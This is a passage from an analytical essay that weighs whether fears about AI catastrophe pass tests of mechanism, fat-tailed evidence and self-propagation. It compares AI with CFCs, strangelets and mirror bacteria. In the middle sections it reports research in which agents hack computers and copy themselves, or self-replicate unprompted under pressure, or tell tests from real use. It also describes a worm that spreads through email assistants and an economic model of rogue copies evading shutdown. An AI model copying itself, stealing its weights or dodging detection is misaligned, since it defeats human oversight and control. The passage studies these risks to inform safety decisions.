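Suppose a forester has a fixed budget for firebreaks. Lightning strikes the north of the forest 100 times a century and the south once, and doubling the firebreaks in a region halves the size of its fires. The plan that minimises expected losses gives the north ten times as many firebreaks as the south. If a northern fire then burns, say, 1 hectare and a southern fire 10, the expected loss is 110 hectares a century. Splitting the firebreaks equally would raise it to 184. But if the two regions' strike rates swap, the expected loss rises to about 1,000 hectares a century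 under the optimised plan and stays at 184 under the equal split.

In the optimised forest, the largest fires happen where the forester least expects them. It is less certain that this produces a true power law. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle derive one only by assuming at least two others. In the forest example, the rule relating firebreaks to fire size is itself a power law.

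Safety training may resemble the forester's plan, since developers concentrate on the failures they expect, and a model that resists every familiar attack could still fail badly against a new one. But Carlson and Doyle's argument covers biology as well as engineering, and would apply to a power grid or an airliner, so by itself it gives little reason to single out AI.

### Adversaries

Failure rates from ordinary use can badly understate the danger from people who are trying to cause failures. Lightning strikes a forest regardless of where the firebreaks are, but an attacker would choose the region with the fewest. If one random input in a billion makes a program fail, ordinary users may never notice, but a hacker who finds that input can use it every day. Attackers are in effect choosing the best of a million options, except that the score they care about is real damage or real money.

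Two kinds of deliberate attack have left enough data for researchers to estimate a tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the number of people whose personal details were lost in each data breach followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1, for organisations of different types and sizes. With an index that low, the expected loss is finite only because a limited number of people have details to lose. A breach of 100 million records probably doesn't do a million times as much harm as a breach of 100.

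*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) contrasts this result with work by Benjamin Edwards and colleagues, who found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of breaches. A log-normal distribution also has a fat tail, but its average is always finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that the tail of financial losses between 2008 and 2020 varies widely with the type of incident, and for some types is consistent with an infinite average. In 624 cases of fraudulent account use, the average loss was about 37 times the median.

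*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset and colleagues, 2007) reports that the severity of terrorist attacks has followed a power law since 1968. A later analysis by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman put the index for deaths at about 1.4, although a log-normal curve fitted the data about as well. At that index, the worst 1% of attacks severe enough for the power law to apply account for about 27% of the expected deaths from such attacks. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law still holds when attacks are separated by type of weapon, but not when they are separated by region or tactic. Some of the apparent power law may come from mixing different kinds of attack.

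These are good reasons to expect fat tails from AI misuse, but the tails were already fat before AI. AI could still make the worst attacks worse just by increasing the number of attempts. Doubling the number of attacks typically makes the largest one 1.6 times as large if the tail index is 1.4, and 2.7 times as large if it is 0.7.

### Software flaws in 2026

AI has already changed how people search for software flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that one tracker had counted 97,664 newly catalogued flaws by mid-November 2026, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar share in July for flaws that AI had found.

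Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit held steady, a doubled total would mean they were exploiting about twice as many. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, advises against calculating that share, since the catalogue has grown partly because more organisations gained the right to add entries.

Neither count measures damage. The exploited share could stay at 1.4% even if one flaw in widely used software caused more harm than all the others combined. The figures show that defenders can search for weak points too, although they may have little time to act on what they find. Most exploitation begins within days of a flaw becoming public, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

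### Records of harm from AI

The most direct way to estimate the tail would be to collect incidents in which AI has caused harm and measure how bad each one was. MIT's AI Incident Tracker comes close to this. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 for severity on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

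Nobody can calculate a tail index from such ratings, because they only put incidents in order. A 5 might be twice as bad as a 4 or a thousand times as bad. Giudici and colleagues therefore measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the ratings, which doesn't require treating the ratings as quantities. They warn that a high value on their index doesn't mean greater severity.

The sample is also incomplete. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes systemic under-reporting of harm from AI. If small incidents are less likely to reach a database than large ones, the tail will look fatter than it is. A record of past incidents also cannot include a catastrophe that only more capable systems could cause.

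### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have had more success predicting how often a model will misbehave. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request still has some small probability p of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p for each request in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

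When they used 900 requests to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, their forecast for misuse was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of tail. For a related quantity, the share of requests above a given risk, their method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, while a rival method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data was wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

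This is evidence against the view that nobody can learn about extremes without first experiencing them. But the forecasts are reliable only if future requests resemble the test set, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They also forecast only the probability of a bad answer, not the severity of the resulting harm, which could range from none to a chemical attack.

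### What insurers see

Insurers need to know the size of losses as well as their frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that works on insuring AI, estimates that harmful incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year. By these estimates, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years, though the report describes the data as too noisy for strong conclusions.

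They also see signs of "thickening tails". In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, saying they had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were bringing lawsuits over deaths. However, the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, whether or not the tail thickens. Four times as many incidents would typically double the largest loss at a tail index of 2 and quadruple it at an index of 1.

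Their point about shared suppliers is stronger. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten firms will have one and there is practically no chance that fifty will. If all the firms use one model and fail only when it does, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. Sharing a model could therefore plausibly cause very large losses, although the number of customers limits their size. Banks or airlines that share ordinary software face the same problem.

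Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become fat-tailed if little is done to control the extremes. They expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion.

### Whether AI passes the tail-evidence test

Harm from cybercrime and terrorism has a fat tail, so alarm about AI misuse in those areas passes the test, though nobody has yet shown how much AI adds to the harm. Nobody can yet apply the test to an AI system that escapes human control, because there are no such losses to measure and no agreed way to extrapolate from smaller failures. The burden of proof is on those raising the alarm, so they can't claim that this case passes, but sceptics can't conclude from the lack of data that the tail is thin.

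Better records would help, especially if they gave losses in money or lives and included near misses, but the answer would still be rough. The standard error of an estimated tail index is about the index divided by the square root of the number of large events, so a hundred large events with an estimated index of 1.1 would leave a range from about 0.9 to 1.3. Expected harm is infinite at 0.9 unless harm has an upper limit, while at 1.3 events rarer than one in a billion account for less than 1% of expected harm.

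Those hundred events would also have to come from similar systems. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, a 64-fold increase in two years. By the time anyone had collected enough incidents to estimate the tail, most would involve systems far less capable than those in use.

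## Artificial intelligence: whether it can spread or improve itself

Nobody has a record of accidents with mirror bacteria either, but biologists know that bacteria copy themselves, and copying can give the distribution of harm a fat tail. Whether AI is similar depends on what people mean when they say it could spread. They might mean that an AI system could copy itself onto other computers, that every deployed copy of a popular model could share a single flaw, or that AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed up development further.

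The propagation test was meant to identify things that copy themselves. A flaw shared by many copies of an AI system is not enough to pass the test, because people installed those copies. Self-improvement makes a system more capable without spreading it, but a more capable system would probably be better at copying itself.

### Systems that copy themselves

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover the steps an AI system would need to replicate. The system would have to obtain money and computers, steal its own weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), install a working copy elsewhere and keep it running. The institute sorted the tasks into 20 families. In 15 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached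 that level in only nine families. Models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

Four months earlier, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that two weaker models could already replicate themselves from start to finish. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gave models from Meta and Alibaba control of a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. It attributes the difference from earlier findings to the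 Fudan group's testing of the complete task, where other evaluators had tested the skills separately.

The difference in difficulty seems more important. The models in the Fudan experiments already had their own files and a machine to run them on, so they did not have to steal weights, pay for a server or pass an identity check. Much simpler programs can copy files under those conditions. The experiments show that the final step is easy, which is compatible with RepliBench's finding that some of the other steps were hard.

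A May 2026 evaluation, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added one of the missing obstacles by requiring the agent to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in a chain across four machines on three continents after a single instruction from a person.

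The target computers were vulnerable by design, so these rates are weak evidence about well-defended ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their models' weights secret, so Claude would have to steal its own weights before it could escape. An open model like Qwen would not have to, because anyone can download its weights.

All these researchers told the models to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead tested whether agents would copy themselves without being asked, and found a marked tendency to do so in more than half of 21 models when a simulated job put them under pressure. It's unclear how far such results apply to real use. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because something in the environment looks fake.

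### Computing power, money and detection

An AI model can't spread as freely as a bacterium, which can grow on whatever food it finds, because each copy of the model needs a computer with enough memory. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual precision. Sending that over a 100-megabit connection takes a little over an hour. A model with a trillion parameters would take almost two days to send and would need a cluster of expensive processors to run. This limit is weakening, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card match the best models of about a year earlier.

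An agent that rents computers has to earn enough to cover the rent. Suppose a copy earns $500 a day, and setting up another copy costs ten days' rent. The table shows R, the average number of further copies each copy can pay for before somebody shuts it down.

| Daily rent | Days before shutdown | Saved over its lifetime | Cost of a new copy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 20 | $2,000 | $4,000 | 0.5 |
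| $200 | 20 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 3 |
| $200 | 5 | $1,500 | $2,000 | 0.75 |

These invented figures illustrate how halving the price of computing could turn a population that dies out into one that grows, and how faster detection could reverse the change. An agent that hijacks computers pays no rent but has to find suitable ones. If one server in 1,000 has both a usable weakness and enough memory, an agent with Opus 4.6's success rate would have to try about 1,200 servers for each new copy, and one with GPT-5.4's rate about 3,000.

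Detection can begin inside the developer's own systems. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion actions by its agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. Outside the company, cloud providers can notice unpaid bills, and owners can notice a stranger using their processors.

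METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considered these obstacles in its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* and found none of them decisive. It thought rogue agents might earn money through cybercrime and spread across many hidden groups of computers. The analysis shows only that R could exceed 1. Nobody has measured R in the real world, where defenders would be looking for the copies. The copies would all run the same model, so a weakness that defenders found in one would probably be present in the rest.

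### One flaw in every copy

The same uniformity is a problem for the people who use AI. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 3. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two firms raises that to about 32, which makes very bad years much more likely.

There is good evidence that such links exist. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and endorse bad decisions. The flaw reached users around the world within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

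Buying from a different supplier protects against shared weaknesses less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, chance alone would give about 33%. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Attacks developed on one model can also work on others, though success rates vary. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed text that defeated the safety training of open models, then tried it on commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't access. It worked about two-thirds of the time against Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of the time against Claude 2.

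A flaw shared by all copies of a model turns local harm into systemic harm, in the terms Taleb and colleagues use for crops. But the damage cannot exceed the number of copies in use multiplied by the most harm each can do. A developer that hosts its own model can also correct every copy at once, which is impossible with genetically modified plants or open models that people have already downloaded.

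In July 2024 a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If shared flaws were sufficient reason for extreme alarm about AI, they would also be sufficient reason for extreme alarm about operating systems.

A flaw shared by many AI assistants can also let a malicious message spread between them. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in 2024 that such a message could make an AI email assistant forward it to other people's assistants, which would then do the same. This passes the propagation test, although the message reproduces rather than the model. The message's reproduction number, R, depends on how many of the assistants that receive it follow its instructions, and developers can lower that number by fixing the flaw.

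### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence on self-improvement changed considerably in late 2026, when METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

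The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

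Progress can also accelerate without feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. People devised that method, and it may have given a one-time boost.

METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's original tests, the time horizon doubled about every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's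 time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Horizons in everyday work appear to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

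Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. IT之家 explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that Claude models then researched how people did each task and rated AI's part in it. Claude was judging its own contribution, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure but hardly explains such a large rise.

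Suppose the 26% is a share of working time. If Claude did that work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a bigger effect, so AI must also be speeding up work that people still lead. This is plausible because by the same ratings Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

### When improvement would run away

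Even a large speed-up leads to runaway growth only if each gain in AI's research ability produces a further gain at least as large. If a doubling of research ability leads to discoveries that add another r doublings, those add r² more, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, the same sum as for mirror bacteria with R replaced by r.

| r | Total doublings | Final ability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
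| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit until something else stops it |

An r slightly below 1 would still produce an enormous change, so the threshold matters less than it seems. In practice, r would also fall as researchers used up the easier improvements.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the strength of this feedback from whether AI speeds up research at all. METR's figures measure only the speed-up. Progress could double in speed even with an r of 0.5, especially while companies are adding computers and staff. In a 2025 model, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate for r of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses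 that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But he adds that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, the part that would help most in estimating r.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the remaining steps will come quickly. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it has multiplied the pace by 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

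Several of Lifland and colleagues' methods extend a recent trend linearly or exponentially, and most of these give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from the same few months of data, much of it from one company. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, and they had not worked out why the model was wrong. Their longer record is mixed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

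### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it is vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, which its supporters had not provided. He expects improvement to slow because good ideas get harder to find, any step that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, and computers need energy and materials.

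One of his examples is the computer chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This big fall in productivity doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. If denser chips had replaced researchers in proportion to their density, progress in chip-making would have kept accelerating.

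Denser chips did not do that, which supports another of Thorstad's arguments, that exponential growth in computing has tended to bring only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in chess ratings. A thousandfold improvement in some technical measure may therefore add much less to research ability. This is probably the best reason to doubt that r exceeds 1 for AI, but METR's findings weaken it a little, because the recent technical gains seem to have sped up research.

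Computing power is the most debated bottleneck. AI researchers need to run experiments, and a million copies of a brilliant researcher might all have to wait for the same processors. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four leading AI companies. Extra research labour could easily make up for scarce computing power in one analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

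### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades too, even if the underlying methods improve quickly, because organisations change slowly and are careful where mistakes can kill. Much useful knowledge also comes only from trying things in the real world, which limits how fast any system can learn. They think this leaves time to control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

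Alexander and his *AI 2027* colleagues replied that adoption was already fast, since many professionals were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. The comparison with electricity is harder to apply to AI companies, which use their own products. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in six months. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would delay AI's benefits, but not AI companies' use of it in their own research. It also would not restrain an AI system that copied itself onto computers without permission.

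The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and people deployed it soon. They mainly disagree about whether that will happen, which again raises the question of how far AI can take over research.

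The tasks in METR's November tests that depend on judgement favour Narayanan and Kapoor more than the time horizons do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. Developers improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

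Epoch AI tested six models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people. An AI improving itself would have to choose which changes to keep, so poor judgement of its own work would be a serious handicap. That handicap may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial by one of Epoch's researchers, but the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

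## How the cases compare under the tests

Nobody knows yet whether AI could spread or improve itself without human help, but most of the other cases clearly fail at least one of the three tests. The table compares the cases on all three. The fifth column shows whether there is an outside bound, which is independent evidence that limits how likely or how large the catastrophe could be.

| Case | Mechanism | Tail evidence | Propagation | Outside bound | Main reason |
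|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing, 1450 | No | No | No | Yes | China had printed books for centuries |
| Pascal's mugger | No | No | No | No | Naming a large number proves nothing |
| Climate change | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ancient climates limit the warming but not the damage |
| Burning air, 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hotter stars contain the same elements |
| Strangelets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon |
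| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | A reactor can release only what it holds |
| Modified crops | No | No | Yes | Partly | Genes escape, but nobody has described a plausible global disaster |
| CFCs, 1930 | No | No | No | No | Nobody had worked out where the gases would go |
| CFCs, 1974 | Yes | No | No | No | Chemists could explain how chlorine destroys ozone |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Doctors had records of earlier pandemics |
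| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | Probably | No | Evolution could not have produced them |
| AI misuse | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weapon | No | Cyberattacks and terrorism already have fat tails |
| AI escaping control | Partly | No | Partly | None found | Models copy themselves in tests, but nobody has measured R in real use |

In the table, CFCs in 1930 have the same entries as Pascal's mugger, so anyone relying on it would have treated a real global danger like a stranger's invented threat. The only danger with a clear yes on all three tests is the 1976 flu, which never came back. Passing the tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to be dangerous, though it can still be a good reason to investigate.

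Printing differs from CFCs only in the outside bound. People in China had printed books for more than five centuries before Gutenberg, and their society had survived. Few Europeans in 1450 would have known this, and those who did could not have used it to predict whether cheap pamphlets would lead to religious wars.

### Where each test goes wrong

A regulator who required a known mechanism of harm before acting would have approved CFCs for over forty years. The same requirement would have delayed protection against radiation. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, long before anyone could explain how radiation damages cells.

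The mechanism test can also let through a danger that isn't real. In the 1960s some chemists thought they had found polywater, a new form of water made by condensing vapour in fine quartz tubes. A letter in *Nature* in 1969 warned that polywater might grow by converting ordinary water and so end life on Earth. The supposed danger had a mechanism and would have spread by itself, but polywater turned out not to exist. If chemists had stopped their experiments because of the warning, they might never have found that out. An outside bound was available from the start, since wet quartz is common in nature and the oceans are still liquid.

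CFCs fail the propagation test, and so does most of climate change, because the warming depends mainly on how much greenhouse gas people release. But part of the extreme tail is self-reinforcing. Weitzman used an estimate that gases released by the warming itself would add 0.067 to f, the strength of the climate's feedbacks. That addition would raise the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 3.6°C, or from 10°C to about 23°C. The propagation test also picks out things that don't threaten civilisation, such as the common cold, which spreads around the world every year.

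Tail evidence is rarely available before the harm occurs. Nuclear power, flu and AI misuse pass the tail-evidence test because people had already recorded many smaller accidents, outbreaks or attacks. A strangelet disaster would have no smaller versions and could happen only once, so no such record could exist beforehand. Requiring tail evidence in such cases would rule out alarm altogether.

Strangelets pass the mechanism and propagation tests, but physicists still dismissed them, partly because of the outside bound. That makes the fifth column the most useful for ending an alarm, though bounds can also be faulty. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom inferred from the Earth's fairly late formation that planet-destroying disasters are rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance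 of lasting long enough for observers to evolve is the same whenever it formed. In that case, the date of the Earth's formation would not help us estimate the rate.

The objection seems right for strangelets, which would destroy one planet at a time. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the places where later planets would have formed. Without the inference from the Earth's age, the limit of one in a trillion per year for colliders loses its support. That leaves an earlier result that the risk from colliders is less than a thousandth of the natural risk, whatever that is. The case against a strangelet disaster still holds because it also rests on theory and on the survival of the Moon and visible stars.

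### Hansson's criteria

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had already looked for such warning signs in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), which considered when a mere possibility of disaster deserves weight. Raising civil servants' pensions might somehow lead to nuclear war, but so might leaving them alone, so the possibility should not affect the decision. But if somebody wanted to replace the common earthworm with a modified species that aerates soil better, Hansson thinks people could reasonably refuse even after scientists had answered every specific worry.

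He identified four features that distinguish the earthworm from the pensions, and presented them as a checklist rather than exact criteria. The table applies them to AI and saccharin, the sweetener that American regulators wrongly suspected of causing cancer in people. It also includes CFCs and printing for comparison.

| Feature | AI | Saccharin, 1879 | CFCs, 1930 | Printing, 1450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
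| More unknowns than the alternative | Yes, if everyone else refuses it too | Yes, compared with sugar | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Europe |
| No limits in space or time | Yes | No, it reaches only people who consume it | Yes | Yes |
| Interferes with a complex system in balance | Yes, economies and computer networks | No, apart from each person's body | Yes, the atmosphere | Yes, church and state |

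Hansson's list gives a better result for CFCs than the three tests did, because it doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism. It also gives some reason to worry less about saccharin than about AI. But printing has all four features, so the list can't explain why AI deserves more alarm than printing did. The problem is mainly the last feature, because Hansson counts economies among the systems people should not disturb carelessly, and every important technology disturbs the economy.

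It is also doubtful whether AI passes the asymmetry test. Hansson says that in serious cases at least one option avoids the uncertainty, but a country that gives up AI while its rivals continue still faces nearly all of that uncertainty.

Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an article about nanotechnology, offers a way to deal with the printing problem. Hansson observes that people can invent unlimited arguments from mere possibility, so he recommends checking whether an argument applies just as well to other technologies, and mostly disregarding it if it does. This makes the proves-too-much objection a routine check. For example, critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't, but Hansson points out that any useful technology could do that.

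One argument about AI fails the same check. As the research group AI Impacts summarises it, AI could give some people far more power, and they might use it to choose futures that most others would consider catastrophic. The group lists the counterargument that this applies to anything that empowers humans.

Hansson also suggests looking for an equally plausible effect in the opposite direction. If AI might find a way to kill everyone, it might also find a cure for a plague that would otherwise have done so. This comparison is a fair answer to a bare possibility, but it no longer works once there is evidence on one side. AI agents have already broken into a computer system in pursuit of a goal, so a critic who relies on symmetry would need comparable evidence that refusing AI is dangerous. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) therefore calls for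 scientists to evaluate the competing arguments before anyone compares them this way.

Some bare possibilities deserve attention because we give up nothing by acting on them. Hansson describes a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should put it down, even though nobody has any reason to think it is loaded. The decision about mirror bacteria is closer to this case than the decision about AI is, because people expect AI to be extremely useful.

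### Manson and Steel on precaution

Another philosopher, Neil Manson, found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle, according to Turner and Hartzell (2004) in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*: a type of damage, a standard of knowledge about what causes it, and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic, and a bare possibility that an activity would cause it is enough to meet the standard. Manson objected that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe, much as critics of Pascal's wager point to rival gods.

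The unknown-tail argument has the same weak standard of knowledge, and the three tests are meant to raise it. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, the precautionary principle won't apply when the science is uncertain, which is when it is needed. Under such a standard, it would not have applied to CFCs in 1930. Any single standard will be too weak in some cases or too strict in others, so the right one probably depends on how burdensome the precaution would be.

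Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, makes the standard adjustable for this reason. He wants precautions to be proportionate to the threat, by which he means that they should be consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets this test. Steel argues that ignoring very weak threats doesn't guarantee consistency, because a precaution's side effects can be serious enough to count. Sunstein had made a similar complaint about strong precaution in general.

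According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Steel would first choose the harm to avoid, then look for the least demanding standard of knowledge that gives consistent advice. If the harm is human extinction, a rule based on mere possibility would forbid both AI and a ban on AI, so the standard has to be higher.

If the rule instead applies only when somebody has described a path to extinction and experiments support at least one important step, power-seeking AI would qualify. Testing models before release would not, so the rule can recommend such tests without contradicting itself. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to justify if the harm to avoid includes lasting tyranny as well as extinction, because governments have often abused the kind of powers needed to enforce it. Even if the ban passed this test, any less burdensome precaution that met the same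 safety target would be preferable on efficiency grounds.

The encyclopedia also describes a stricter proposal by Stephen Gardiner, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. It applies only if nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, the other options have unacceptable outcomes and the threats are realistic. A ban on creating mirror bacteria fits these conditions well, but a ban on AI doesn't, because people care a great deal about what they would lose. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer.

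### Whether past false alarms are reassuring

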